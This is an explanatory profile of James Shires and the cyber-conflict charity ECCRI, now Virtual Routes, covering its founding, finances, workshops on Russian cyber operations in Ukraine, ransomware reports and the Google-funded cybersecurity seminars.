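# James Shires and the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative

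## How the initiative was founded and what Shires does in it

The European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative (ECCRI) is a British charity, founded in August 2020, that promotes the study of cyber conflict, in which states and other groups use hacking and related digital means to spy on, disrupt or coerce opponents. James Shires, a scholar of cybersecurity and international politics, was one of its first three trustees and now directs it with another of them, Max Smeets. Since November 2024 the charity and a sister company have both used the name Virtual Routes. They hold meetings, publish reports, train people early in their careers and run an online magazine, Binding Hook, whose managing editors are Shires and Smeets.

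### A field with an American centre

Research on cyber conflict centres on cyber operations, which are planned intrusions into computer systems, or disruptions of them, to steal information or cause an effect. Researchers want to know who carries out these operations, what they gain, and whether threats or agreed rules can restrain them. Part of the difficulty is technical. Cyber defence and cyber offence are hard to tell apart, according to an essay from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded work in the field.

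In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict and Competition*, Chesney and Smeets (2020) write that the press reports hacks, leaks and espionage almost daily, and that a varied group of states say they are looking into offensive capabilities. The essay introduced a special issue of an American journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, and came out two months after ECCRI became a charity. The issue's two editors challenged how scholars often study cyber attacks and thought the field needed an "intervention".

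Smeets was thus making his case through an American outlet, with a law professor from the University of Texas as co-editor. Such American involvement was fairly typical. The Carnegie essay reports on a "State of the Field" conference that the Cyber Conflict Studies Association held in New York, with Columbia University as host and two American foundations as sponsors. In *Cyber conflict short of war: a European strategic vacuum*, Tobias Liebetrau, a Danish-based researcher, sets out to take the subject beyond its "dominating US context" by comparing the Netherlands, France and Norway. All three governments accept that operations too limited to count as war are changing their strategic position.

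In an early description, preserved in Policy Commons' *European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative*, ECCRI promised "a European venue for academic and policy dialogue on cyber conflict". It did not specify there what Europe had lacked, so American predominance in the field is a likely but undocumented reason for the founding.

Myriam Dunn Cavelty, Tobias Pulver and Smeets think the balance has since shifted. In their 2024 *Binding Hook* article, "European influence in cyber conflict studies is growing", they report that European scholars are publishing a rising number of articles on cyber conflict, and that this work is shaping both the field and policymaking. A rising number is weaker evidence than a rising share, because American output may have grown as fast over the same years. The authors are also not disinterested, since Smeets co-directs the organisation that publishes *Binding Hook*,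 which exists to bring this growth about.

There are other signs of a European research community, though they don't measure its growth. *Cybersecurity and the politics of knowledge production*, by Cristiano, Kurowska and colleagues, has nine authors at nine European institutions, including Shires, Dunn Cavelty and Liebetrau. The community is small, and the people who assess the field are often the people who built it. In November 2024 the British journal *International Affairs* ran a special section on cybersecurity. The contents list in IDFR's *International Affairs Volume 100, Issue 6* (2024) includes articles on Danish technology diplomacy, the geopolitics of EU cybersecurity and the evolution of cyber conflict studies.

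### Three trustees

ECCRI joined the Charity Commission's register on 10 August 2020, according to its entry there under its present name, *Virtual Routes Community*. Smeets, Shires and Monica Kaminska became trustees the same day, with Smeets as chair. Kaminska now uses the surname Kello and appears under that name in the charity's accounts.

Who counts as a founder depends on biographical notes, and these use different words for different people:

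- Smeets is "co-founder and Director" in the biography *Max Smeets*.
- Kello is a "founding trustee and board member" in EU Cyber Direct's *Monica Kello*.
- Shires is "co-founder and trustee" in an author note from the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

Shires can fairly be called a co-founder. A bookseller's note is weak evidence for this on its own, but publishers normally supply such notes using information from the authors, and this one names Smeets alongside Shires. The register also supports the claim, since Shires held office from the charity's first day. It is less clear how the three divided the early work, and the job titles and appointment dates don't show who first had the idea.

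Before the initiative, Shires, Smeets and Kello had all earned doctorates from Oxford, and Shires and Smeets had been affiliated with its Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. Shires and Kello have also been fellows of The Hague Program, a cybersecurity research group at Leiden University.

### From Leiden and Chatham House to co-director

According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank where he was a nonresident fellow, Shires studied at Cambridge and at Birkbeck, University of London, before his Oxford doctorate in international relations. EU Cyber Direct's *James Shires* lists him as an assistant professor in cybersecurity governance at Leiden. He then became a senior research fellow in cyber policy at Chatham House, the London international affairs institute.

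Shires worked first at Leiden and then at Chatham House before becoming co-director of both ECCRI and its sister company, according to *James Shires*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He most likely left Chatham House for the co-directorship in late 2023 or in 2024. The bookseller's note for *Cyberspace and Instability*, a 2023 book he edited with Smeets and Robert Chesney, lists him as still at Chatham House and a trustee of ECCRI, and doesn't mention him directing it. The RUSI profile must date from September 2023 or later, because it mentions the sister company, which was created that month. It probably predates November 2024, because it uses the names that both bodies gave up then.

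Smeets's title also changed, from "Director" in the earlier biography to co-director of both bodies in ONE Conference's *Max Smeets*, a speaker profile from a Dutch cybersecurity event. ECCRI therefore seems to have begun with one director and gained a second at about the time it acquired a company, although Shires had shared legal responsibility for the charity all along. Smeets has combined his directorship with a research post at ETH Zurich.

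As a trustee, Shires still shares responsibility for the charity's money and strategy, and he signed the 2024 annual report on behalf of the board. He also edits and writes for Binding Hook.

Shires's research overlaps with the organisation's interests. His first book, *The Politics of Cybersecurity in the Middle East* (2021), covers a region where governments use digital tools against both rival states and their own citizens. He has also written on the regulation of spyware, software that secretly turns a phone into a listening device, and on hack-and-leak operations, in which intruders steal private documents and publish them for political effect. Both topics concern the effects of cyber conflict on people's lives as well as damage to machines. Two of his 2024 pieces for Binding Hook cover similar subjects. With Smeets and Hannah-Sophie Weber, he examined Predatory Sparrow, a self-described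 activist group that professes ethical restraint although its attacks on Iran clearly break international norms. With Stella Blumfelde, Kamil Bojarski and others, he reviewed a book on how journalists and researchers exposed abuses of the Pegasus spyware.

### Aims, members and money

ECCRI's legal purpose is to "advance education for the public benefit in relation to cyber conflict and statecraft". Under its governing document, the charity may, for example, promote the study of national cyber strategies, of the technologies of attack and defence, of partnerships between governments and companies, and of regional cooperation to prevent conflict. It may also set up joint research and mentoring among universities, governments and non-profit bodies. The list is explicitly open-ended, which gave the directors room when they later wanted to do other things.

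ECCRI used to describe itself as a "member-driven organization", which fits its legal form. It is a charitable incorporated organisation of the "association" type, which under English law can have a voting membership wider than its trustees. In practice, the trustees mostly take the lead. According to Virtual Routes Community's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), people express interest in becoming trustees, and the existing trustees vet them and put them forward at the annual general meeting for confirmation. The trustees also consult an advisory board of twelve, as the constitution requires. There are now four trustees, including Jasmin Stadler, who joined in July 2024, and the two co-directors.

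The sums are small, as the Charity Commission's *Financial history Virtual Routes Community* shows.

| Period ending | Income | Spending | Public money within income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | £49,590 | £5,530 | none recorded |
| 31 December 2022 | £39,770 | £30,790 | none recorded |
| 31 December 2023 | £119,680 | £86,260 | £50,400 (contract) |
| 31 December 2024 | £134,840 | £123,490 | £94,890 (grant) |

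The charity's income more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, and much of the rise came from public money, which made up about 42 per cent of income in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. The 2024 public money was a single grant, probably from UK Research and Innovation, the British state's research funder, which pays for the charity's part in a four-year project called REMIT. Maastricht University coordinates REMIT, which brings together nine partners from eight countries to study how technology might help revive international cooperation. The charity leads the work on the economic and social forces that shape how technology is governed. REMIT's main funding is European, but since Brexit a British partner has had to get its share from British sources.

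The charity ended 2024 with just under £98,000 in hand. It paid its trustees only expenses that year, totalling £647. These figures cover only the charity, because the company that makes up the other half of the organisation keeps separate accounts.

That company is the European Cyber Conflict Research Incubator, or ECCRI CIC. Graphlytic's *EUROPEAN CYBER CONFLICT RESEARCH INCUBATOR CIC*, which draws on open ownership data, dates it to 26 September 2023. A community interest company (CIC) is a British legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose, with legal limits on what they can do with their assets. According to DevelopmentAid's *Virtual Ruotes*, a directory entry that reproduces the organisation's account of its own history (and misspells its name), ECCRI's directors created the company and named the charity in its founding articles as the "asset-locked body". If the company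 closes, everything it owns passes to the charity. The two are otherwise legally independent, though they share a name, a logo, a mission and a postal address in Barnstaple, Devon.

### From ECCRI to Virtual Routes

In November 2024 the charity became Virtual Routes Community and the company became Virtual Routes Incubator. The directors' explanation, as reproduced by DevelopmentAid, was essentially that the old name had become too narrow, because the organisation no longer worked only on Europe or only on cyber conflict, and it did far more than research. Its new mission is to tackle "the impact of digital and emerging technologies on global affairs" through research, teaching and public outreach. The directors now talk about hacking, unequal access to technology and the use of technology as an economic weapon.

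The charity had widened its work before it changed its name. The clearest example is Binding Hook, an outlet for opinion and analysis by researchers and practitioners, which the charity launched in November 2023, a year before the name change. Binding Hook covers conventional cybersecurity, but also any effect of digital and emerging technologies on the security of people, organisations and states. One of its 2024 articles, for example, traces how drones changed the war in Ukraine. REMIT, too, is about the governance of technology in general. The other three of the charity's five main activities in 2024 stayed closer to the original subject: a public forum in Oxford, monthly online workshops for research in progress, and a fellowship in cybersecurity.

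The organisation's geographic focus has changed less than the directors' explanation implies. An older Charity Commission register entry, *EUROPEAN CYBER CONFLICT RESEARCH INITIATIVE*, describes ECCRI as operating worldwide "with a regional focus on Europe". The current entry still describes its work as worldwide but omits the regional focus. However, the countries listed on the charity's register page are all European. Besides England and Wales, they are Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. Binding Hook's coverage still centres on Europe, and RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), an essay collection with an editor who is also an associate of Virtual Routes, describes the organisation as "a European think tank".

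The trustees amended the charity's constitution in July 2024, four months before the new name came into use, but its registered legal purpose, which concerns cyber conflict and statecraft, has not changed.

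## Meetings and reports, from the war in Ukraine to ransomware

ECCRI's work on the war in Ukraine began with a closed roundtable in Tallinn on 30 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The guests included people who investigate and respond to cyber attacks, company representatives, academics, and officials from governments and international institutions. In July, Kaminska, Shires and Smeets (2022) summarised the main points of the discussion in *Cyber Operations during the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine*.

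Before the war, British and American officials had warned of Russia's vast cyber capabilities. By the time of the roundtable, some experts thought the warnings had been too strong, according to The Record's *Lessons learned from Russia’s cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022). Russian attacks had been fairly unsophisticated, and some just reworked known malware. The report argued that Russia would have attacked harder at the start if it could, and so might have no capability in reserve. That inference is shaky, because a government can have other reasons to hold back its best tools. ECCRI gathered a second group the following winter, and some participants thought Russia might be saving its more sophisticated malware for later.

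The second workshop took place on 28 February 2023 with support from the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Shires, then at Chatham House, wrote the workshop report with three co-authors. The NCSC had commissioned it for its annual conference in Belfast that April, according to Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023). Most of the report's claims come from unnamed participants, so it is a poor guide to Shires's own views.

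### What the second workshop concluded

Participants agreed that Russia was conducting cyber operations in Ukraine at an unprecedented volume, led by its military intelligence agency, the GRU. Grossman, Kaminska and colleagues (2023), in *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War*, cite counts of at least 16 new "wipers", programs that destroy data, in the first year. Almost none could spread by themselves, unlike NotPetya, an earlier Russian wiper that had spread far beyond its intended targets. The GRU had come to favour simple wipers such as CaddyWiper, which its operators could alter quickly, use and discard. Participants attributed some of this haste to politics in Moscow, where the GRU felt it had to justify the rapid growth of its role in cyberspace.

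Russian operators mostly spied before the invasion, then released HermeticWiper against Ukrainian government agencies and banks on 23 February 2022. On the day of the invasion, an attack disabled Viasat satellite modems in Ukraine and, as a side effect, shut down wind turbines in Germany. More wipers followed in the spring, along with malware aimed at the power grid. The operators returned mainly to espionage from May to September, then resumed destructive attacks in October.

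These phases roughly match those of the ground war, but participants disagreed about how much of this Russia had planned. They generally accepted that Russia timed HermeticWiper to coincide with the invasion, but only some saw the Viasat attack as a clear case of high-level coordination. In the autumn attacks on infrastructure, Russian operators seemed to use access they had gained months before. Some participants thought the operators had deliberately kept it for the right moment, while others saw chance or opportunism. The group conceded that nobody may ever know for certain.

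Participants thought that Western observers often overestimate the coordination between the Russian state and the gangs behind ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. The Russian government shelters these gangs as long as they leave Russian organisations alone, but it doesn't usually choose their targets. A few attendees argued that gangs often have a political effect almost by accident, while chasing money. Others pointed out that the Kremlin can form links with them very quickly when it wants to. The war had also made criminals harder to tell apart from hacktivists, who hack for political causes. Some self-described hacktivists seemed more interested in money than politics, while some attackers encrypted Ukrainian data and never asked for a ransom.

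Participants also worried about the Ukrainian side. The IT Army of Ukraine had recruited volunteers from around the world by making attacks on Russian targets feel like a game and giving clear step-by-step instructions. Civilians who join in can lose their protection under the laws of war, and untrained people are more likely to cause damage beyond the intended target. Participants wondered what these volunteers would do after the war, and saw no good legal framework for dealing with them.

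Several attendees said technology companies played the major role in Ukraine's digital defence, with governments supporting them. In the hours before the invasion, senior officials and companies worked together to warn all 30 NATO members about a new wiper. To illustrate the imbalance, Grossman and colleagues compared a British aid package of £6.35 million with the more than $400 million that Microsoft said it had committed. The comparison favours Microsoft because the British figure covers a single package from one ministry, while Microsoft's is the company's own total for the war to date.

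Participants agreed less on what should follow from this. Some said that companies can't help for free indefinitely, so governments should expect to pay. Others thought the largest technology companies couldn't realistically stay neutral. Some also questioned the triumphant tone of the whole discussion, because it wasn't clear which kinds of corporate help had made a material difference.

Participants credited resilience for Ukraine's ability to keep going under constant attack. The country had been learning since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and it knew Russian methods well. Participants thought its experience counted against the idea that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Specialists often assume this because an attacker needs only one gap, while a defender has to protect everything.

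They were much more cautious about lessons for other wars, especially a possible war over Taiwan. Ukraine is a large country with land borders to several friendly states, so help can arrive overland. Russia had also prepared badly, a mistake other attackers are unlikely to repeat, and Taiwan faces a very different adversary. The Tallinn group had already called Ukraine a doubtful test case because all the major attacks there since 2014 had come during a war in which conventional weapons mattered more, as The Record reported.

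Such warnings can easily get lost in coverage for a wider audience. The official announcement, WiredGov's *New analysis highlights strength of Ukraine's defence against “unprecedented” Russian offensive*, stressed the pace of Russia's offensive and Ukraine's resilience, and Computer Weekly wrote of a "masterclass in withstanding cyber war".

### From a closed room to a public report

Both reports came about in much the same way. ECCRI invited experts to a private meeting on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to them. The authors then chose which parts of the discussion to publish, and consulted the attendees first. ECCRI described the Tallinn meeting as "off-the-record" in the introduction that appears in EWDN's *Lessons learned from cyber operations during the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, but elsewhere as a meeting under the Chatham House Rule. Strictly speaking, nobody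 may publish what they hear off the record, so a public report is possible only under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it.

The method gives researchers access to officials and company analysts who know about undisclosed incidents. They can speak more freely when their employers don't have to answer for what they say. A workshop report can also record disagreements, such as the one over Viasat, that a government statement would probably leave out.

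The drawback is that readers can't judge the speakers. Grossman and colleagues write of "some", "several" or "many" participants without saying how many people were in the room. When several attendees call companies the major players in Ukraine's defence, it matters a good deal whether they work for those companies, but readers can't find out. The report's examples of useful cooperation between government and industry include Industry 100, a scheme that the NCSC runs. Readers also can't tell whether the agency's own staff brought the scheme up, which is awkward even if the agency didn't influence the text.

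The 2023 report's 40 footnotes partly make up for this by letting a reader check individual facts, such as the count of wipers. But many of them cite publications by Microsoft, Google, Mandiant and other companies that sell or produce cyber threat intelligence, meaning evidence and analysis about who is attacking computer systems, how and why. Threat intelligence practitioners also took part in the discussion. The footnotes and the discussion may therefore come from the same people, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

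The participants recognised several limits. Threat intelligence analysts concentrate on hacking and sometimes lack the skills or time to follow the rest of a war. Western observers see little of Russia's military planning, and victims have left many incidents unreported. Ukraine has talked openly about some attacks on civilian infrastructure but revealed very little about its own military hacking. The report is good evidence of what well-placed specialists believed in early 2023, but much weaker evidence of what Russia intended or how much harm it did.

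About ten weeks before the second workshop, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*. Bateman (2022) used a wide range of public data to assess how much the operations had helped Russia militarily. He wanted to bridge the gap between cyber specialists and general military analysts, which ECCRI's participants also complained about. Readers can check a study based on public data much more easily than an account of a closed workshop, but it leaves out what the workshop's participants know and haven't published.

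### Tempo and effect

The workshop's finding about the tempo of Russian attacks has held up as far as their number is concerned. The Gaze's *Ukraine’s Cyber Resilience* covers a later report on three years of war, in which Ukraine's state communications service and a partner body described a dramatic surge in Russian attacks. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in stressing the threat, but its account agrees with the workshop's.

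In the same month that ECCRI's report came out, SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, concluded that cyber operations had not had major strategic effects on Ukraine's capacity to resist. Their greatest value, it said, still seemed to be in intelligence and reconnaissance. This did not contradict ECCRI's participants, who agreed on the volume of GRU activity but accepted that its impact was hard to measure.

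Chatham House was more critical of Russia in a research paper about the cyber and information sides of the war. It suggested that Russia's cyber forces may have been poorly prepared for a long war and may have wasted their early advantages. It also cited Google's finding that the destructive attacks around the time of the invasion had less impact than earlier Russian campaigns against Ukraine.

On this reading, the fast tempo may have been partly a sign of weakness. Operators who had not planned for a long war would have had to keep improvising, and would probably have used simple, disposable wipers. Some of ECCRI's participants came close to this view when they doubted that the GRU still had the resources to develop a complex wiper. ECCRI's phrase "remarkable speed and flexibility" is therefore compatible with the later criticism, though it makes the Russian effort sound more impressive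 than the evidence on results supports.

### The Oxford Cyber Forum

ECCRI's next major meeting, the Oxford Cyber Forum, was more open. ECCRI held it on 27 June 2024 with Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government and with support from NATO. According to the school's *The Oxford Cyber Forum*, the announced speakers included David van Weel, a NATO assistant secretary general; Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command; and Jen Easterly, who directed the American cyber defence agency CISA. The planned themes ranged from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to ransomware and artificial intelligence.

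Riley Phillips attended the forum at Oxford and wrote about it for a research group at Virginia Tech. The day began with a workshop for people early in their careers, run by the threat intelligence company Mandiant. *Reflecting on the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative Forum at Oxford University* describes a group of ten discussing what threat intelligence offers policymakers. They also discussed election security, where an attacker may need only to create the impression of interference. Officials then face a dilemma, because warning the public about disinformation can help the attacker. Phillips wrote that the workshop raised more questions than it answered.

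Two sessions under the Chatham House Rule followed. In the first, speakers from the Dutch defence ministry, ECCRI's fellowship and the consultancy PwC discussed how state hacking had changed. One theme was China's use of contractors, who have improved by competing with one another. The second session, on military policy, had speakers from US Cyber Command, NATO and Johns Hopkins University. Much of it concerned "pre-positioning", in which an attacker breaks into a system such as a power or water network and waits until the access becomes useful. Participants also discussed when a cyber attack would trigger Article 5, NATO's commitment to collective defence.

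The last session was open to the public and broadcast online. Easterly spoke with Ciaran Martin, a professor at the Blavatnik School, about defending the networks behind services such as water and healthcare. Many organisations that run these services are attractive targets with little money for security.

Phillips's account is mostly about China and pre-positioning and doesn't mention Gaza, ransomware or Shires. These are one person's notes, so the speakers may have discussed Gaza and ransomware too, but the notes suggest that attention had moved somewhat away from Russia since the Ukraine workshops.

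### Ransomware and other work since 2025

Ransomware was a side issue at the 2023 workshop, where participants noted that states were struggling to disrupt the gangs. Virtual Routes later ran a workshop devoted to ransomware at CyCon, the conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, and publishes the Pharos reports on ransomware jointly with RUSI.

The first of these, Smeets's *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It* (2025), divides a ransomware group's work into 11 stages and examines what governments have done to interfere with each. He draws on a tracker of government countermeasures that Virtual Routes maintains and on his own book, *Ransom War*. He concludes that countries need stronger national strategies. The CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) cites the report.

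The fourth Pharos report, which the German foreign ministry funded, deals with how to tell whether an intervention has worked. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, propose grading each one on four dimensions:

- severity
- scope
- longevity and reversibility
- signalling value

They also separate effects on a single group from effects on the wider criminal economy, and apply the framework to actions against REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. One purpose is to stop officials from mistaking publicity for impact.

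In early 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a notorious ransomware gang. Several participants in the 2023 workshop noted that REvil had stopped being a major operation months earlier. The arrests may have sent a signal, but there was little left of the gang to disrupt, so they were a smaller blow than they seemed. Participants as a whole doubted that Russia's attitude to cybercrime had really changed.

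The Pharos reports are easier to check than the workshop reports because they rely on named cases and a public tracker. Shires co-wrote both Ukraine reports but not the first or fourth Pharos report.

His own contributions in this period were closer to diplomacy. He took part in a panel on commercial hacking tools at the Pall Mall Process in Paris, a subject that follows from his earlier research on spyware. France and the UK started the process in February 2024 and brought governments and others together in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *The Pall Mall Process Enters a Decisive Phase* (2025), the two countries want to shape international norms for these tools and limit their spread and misuse.

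In October 2026 Shires and Smeets both contributed to a study visit in Zug and Zurich (Virtual Routes, 2026). The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, hosted the visit for the officials its member governments name as their contact points on cyber security. These contact points allow states to reach one another quickly when an incident might cause a crisis.

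Virtual Routes has also put on more events of its own, including the first Binding Hook Live, a live version of its magazine. In October 2026 it announced a series of expert talks at its London office. Virtual Routes' *Ironmonger House Talks* (2026) describes them as conversations on emerging technology and security.

The same month, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker, awarded the organisation $1.25 million over three years to set up a new research body, according to Virtual Routes' *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory* (2026). That is about $417,000 a year, more than twice the charity's total income in 2024.

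## Training students and early-career professionals

Virtual Routes runs two main training programmes. The year-long European Cybersecurity Fellowship prepares a small group of early-career professionals for work on cybersecurity policy. Google's philanthropic arm funds the other programme, the Google.org Cybersecurity Seminars, which aim to train 2,800 students at more than 20 universities and have them help 3,500 local organisations.

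### The European Cybersecurity Fellowship

The fellowship is older than the summer bootcamp for graduate students. Virtual Routes' page *Cybersecurity and AI Summer Bootcamp* lists five cohorts of fellows, from 2022–2023 to 2026–2027. The 2023–2024 fellows attended workshops, practised writing opinion pieces, learned about threat intelligence from Mandiant and travelled to Brussels. The programme also included grants. This mix suits people who may later advise officials, because they will have to read technical reports critically and explain them briefly to people who haven't read them.

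The most recent call for applications closed on 8 February 2026 and was probably for the 2026–2027 cohort. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, applicants had to live in a European country, be under 35 and have good English. They could come from government, civil society, journalism, business or academia, and had to send a CV and an essay on a set topic. The programme still centres on workshops and policy writing, and participants also get access to conferences and other Virtual Routes events.

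That access can help someone starting out a good deal. The fellowship had a speaker at the Oxford Cyber Forum, for example. But one appearance doesn't show how the fellowship affects most fellows' careers, and if a programme selects strong applicants, many of them would probably do well anyway.

### How the seminars work

Google announced the seminars in autumn 2023, when it opened a security centre in Málaga, Spain. In *A $10 million program to train students in cybersecurity across Europe*, Google named ECCRI CIC, then less than three months old, as its partner.

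Under the original plan, Google.org would give eight universities in eight European countries up to $1 million in funding. It would also pay ECCRI CIC to write an entry-level curriculum, translate it into eight languages and train the universities to teach it. Any other academic institution could use the curriculum for free. Each funded university would then have two years to run at least two seminars, open to students with no experience. Every student would help at least two community organisations protect themselves against attacks.

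The last step comes from the United States, where students in university cybersecurity clinics help local organisations, much as law students do in legal clinics. Google funds American clinics too. When the European programme's universities met in Málaga in December 2024, they heard from the consortium of American clinics and a clinic at the University of Texas.

By then the programme had grown. Google's *$15 million to support hands-on cybersecurity education* lists 20 universities: 17 in Europe, including two in Ukraine, two in South Africa and one in the United Arab Emirates. Google now says it committed the $15 million in 2023, although its announcement that year put the figure at $10 million.

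Grants seem to be capped at about $1 million per country. Science in Poland reported that two Polish universities shared that amount. Two Romanian universities expected $500,000 each. Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, one of the Polish recipients, announced that the money would create a programme for 1,600 students. That would be more than half the target for all the universities together. Google's original target for the whole programme was also 1,600, so the university may have mistaken that figure for its own.

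Virtual Routes acts as an intermediary between Google and the universities. It selected the universities, according to the Polish and Romanian announcements, and it helps them adapt the curriculum to local needs. It also brings them together once a year. The *Malaga Network Event Agenda*, published by the programme's Italian partner, Fondazione Mondo Digitale, shows who led the sessions at the 2024 meeting. Virtual Routes staff led sessions on teaching resources, common difficulties and how to attract a wider range of students. An employee of Google, which funds the programme, led the session on "Success Metrics and Reporting Requirements".

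Google justifies the programme by citing a shortage of cybersecurity professionals in Europe. It put the shortage at up to 500,000 people in 2023 and at 883,000 in the later announcement, without explaining the increase. An entry-level course can't fill many of these jobs directly, because employers are short of trained specialists, but it could draw in students who had never considered the field. Virtual Routes also ran four online careers sessions for students in the programme between June and October 2026, according to its *Securing the digital future*.

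### Shires's part

*Redefining an Underground Economy* (2024), the Jackson School of International Studies' announcement of a talk Shires gave to an American university, includes a biography that says he "runs" the seminars with ECCRI CIC. The biography also gives 2023, the year the seminars began, as the end of his Chatham House post.

At the Málaga meeting, Shires gave opening remarks with Smeets and two Google representatives. On the second day, he and a colleague, YuYing Mak, introduced the universities to Reach, the programme's online platform, and he closed the event. He has also visited participating universities. It is fair to say he runs the programme if that means he shares responsibility for it, but Smeets was equally prominent in Málaga, and other staff do much of the work. Mak, for example, represented Virtual Routes at a results event in Milan.

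### One university's numbers

In Romania, Transilvania University of Brașov took on the programme with West University of Timișoara as its partner. They planned to train 100 students to serve 125 local organisations, according to Transilvania University of Brașov's *UNITBV* (2025).

In the first phase, students learn to detect threats, secure networks and carry out security audits. They also study ethical hacking, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The university then turns the course material and practical exercises into a set of services. In the second phase, students deliver these services as interns in local organisations, with a scholarship and a mentor. Charities, public bodies and small businesses can request help through an online platform.

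The university's announcement put the grant at $500,000, but its project sheet, *Cybersecurity Seminars by Google.org*, gives a budget of $356,000 for September 2024 to December 2026. The difference might be Timișoara's share, though neither document explains it. Depending on which figure is used, the project costs $3,560 or $5,000 per student, or about $2,850 or $4,000 per organisation. That could be good value if a student finds and fixes a serious weakness, but poor value if the organisation only gets a short talk.

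The dean in charge, Titus Bălan, wants the services to continue after Google's two years of funding. They have some chance of continuing because the platform and course materials will already exist, but the university would still have to pay for mentors and scholarships.

### Targets and results

The Brașov plan has the same ratio of organisations to students as the programme's overall targets, which Google's *Transforming Cybersecurity* gives. The minimum figures on the Technical University of Munich's project page, *Cybersecurity Polygon Program*, also have this ratio, so these two participating universities probably worked from a common formula.

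| | Students | Organisations | Organisations per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, 2023 plan | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2 |
| Whole programme, later plan | 2,800 | 3,500 | 1.25 |
| Brașov and Timișoara, plan | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| Munich, plan | over 200 | over 250 | 1.25 |
| Masaryk University, result | over 270 | 320 "engagements" | about 1.2 |

Between the two overall plans, the target for students rose by 75 per cent, but the target for organisations rose by only 9 per cent. Google hasn't given a reason. Perhaps helping two organisations was too much to ask of a beginner.

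The clearest results come from Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic. Virtual Routes' *From university to community*, published around the project's closing ceremony in late 2026, reports that over 270 students took part and that their 320 engagements with local organisations reached 7,700 people. If each engagement was with a different organisation, the university accounts for about 9 per cent of the programme's target, but students may have visited some organisations more than once. "Reached" could also mean anything from repairing someone's network to giving a talk they attended.

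Other universities have reported progress in less detail. The Technical University of Cluj-Napoca (2025) finished its first round in June 2025, with students from three courses. The Milan project runs until December 2026 and Munich's until the start of 2027, so a count for the whole programme cannot be complete before then.

In Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *How digital security professionals are trained*, two schools in the Milan area describe the different kinds of help they got from the seminars. At the Primo Levi school in Bollate, a young lawyer who had trained in the programme helped write a plan for adopting artificial intelligence and new school rules, a process that involved about 140 teachers and 12 administrative staff. At the Maggiolini institute in Parabiago, the project checked the security of the electronic register, website, firewalls and servers.

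Each school counts as one organisation, although one mainly got help with governance and the other a technical review. Both accounts come from a celebratory event that a programme partner helped organise, and neither covers whether the school had fewer security incidents afterwards. Checking later whether the schools had kept up the changes would provide better evidence than a larger number of visits. The programme takes measurement seriously enough to have held a workshop on it at its November 2025 meeting in Paris.

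In October 2025 Virtual Routes launched a Cybersecurity Services Centre, which offers organisations free support. They apply directly to Virtual Routes, so the centre could reach places without a participating university nearby. The centre also shifts Virtual Routes further from research towards providing services.

### Google's money and independence

Google contributes products as well as money. It offers the universities free Titan Security Keys, small devices that protect online accounts, and the 2023 plan included lessons from its employees on how to use its Advanced Protection Program. The Málaga meeting took place on Google's campus. In Paris the introductory speaker was the head of customer engineering for Google Cloud Security in the region, according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *The international network of Cybersecurity Seminars in Paris*. The seminars thus introduce Google's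 products to future security staff, and perhaps to the organisations they help. This gives Google a commercial interest in the programme as well as a charitable one, though that doesn't make the training bad, and a security key is useful to a school whoever makes it.

This matters because Google is also part of what Virtual Routes studies. ECCRI's 2023 report on Ukraine discussed technology companies' part in the war and cited Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, which also trained the fellows. Google also sponsors an essay prize at Virtual Routes, and Smeets gave quotes to Google's magazine for an article that promotes several of the company's security products and ends by describing the seminars.

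Virtual Routes promises "independent, objective, and thorough research" in the account of itself that DevelopmentAid reproduces. It has some protection against pressure from Google:

- The charity has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, according to its Charity Commission entry.
- The seminars are a partnership with the company, not the charity.
- Google's money for the seminars pays for teaching, not research.
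- Other funders, including the German foreign ministry and the Hewlett Foundation, pay for some of the research.

The first two protections are weaker than they look. A charity's policy doesn't automatically bind a separate company. Shires and Smeets direct both organisations, so they would have to manage any conflict between Google's interests and the charity's research themselves. Google hasn't said in its announcements how much of the $15 million goes to Virtual Routes, so it's hard to tell how badly the organisation would suffer if Google withdrew.

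The universities and partners that describe the programme don't raise this concern, but they also benefit from Google's money, so their silence is only weak evidence that there is no problem. Nothing in their accounts suggests that Google has influenced a research finding, and the concern is based on the incentives that the funding creates rather than on any known incident.

If Google's money has an effect, it is probably on which subjects Virtual Routes chooses. Its work on Russian military hackers and ransomware gangs rarely threatens Google's interests, so the funding gives little reason to doubt that work. The organisation's newer interest in who owns and controls technology is more sensitive, because Google is one of the most powerful owners. A researcher there might find it easier to write about something else even if Google never complained. Outsiders would struggle to detect this,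 because they can't see which articles researchers decided not to write.

Readers could better judge the risk if Virtual Routes disclosed its income from Google and noted the funding on any publication that discusses Google. The pressure may be greatest around the end of 2026, when several of the university projects finish. To continue the seminars on the same scale, Virtual Routes will have to persuade Google to renew its support or find another donor willing to spend millions of dollars.

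## How artificial intelligence entered the work

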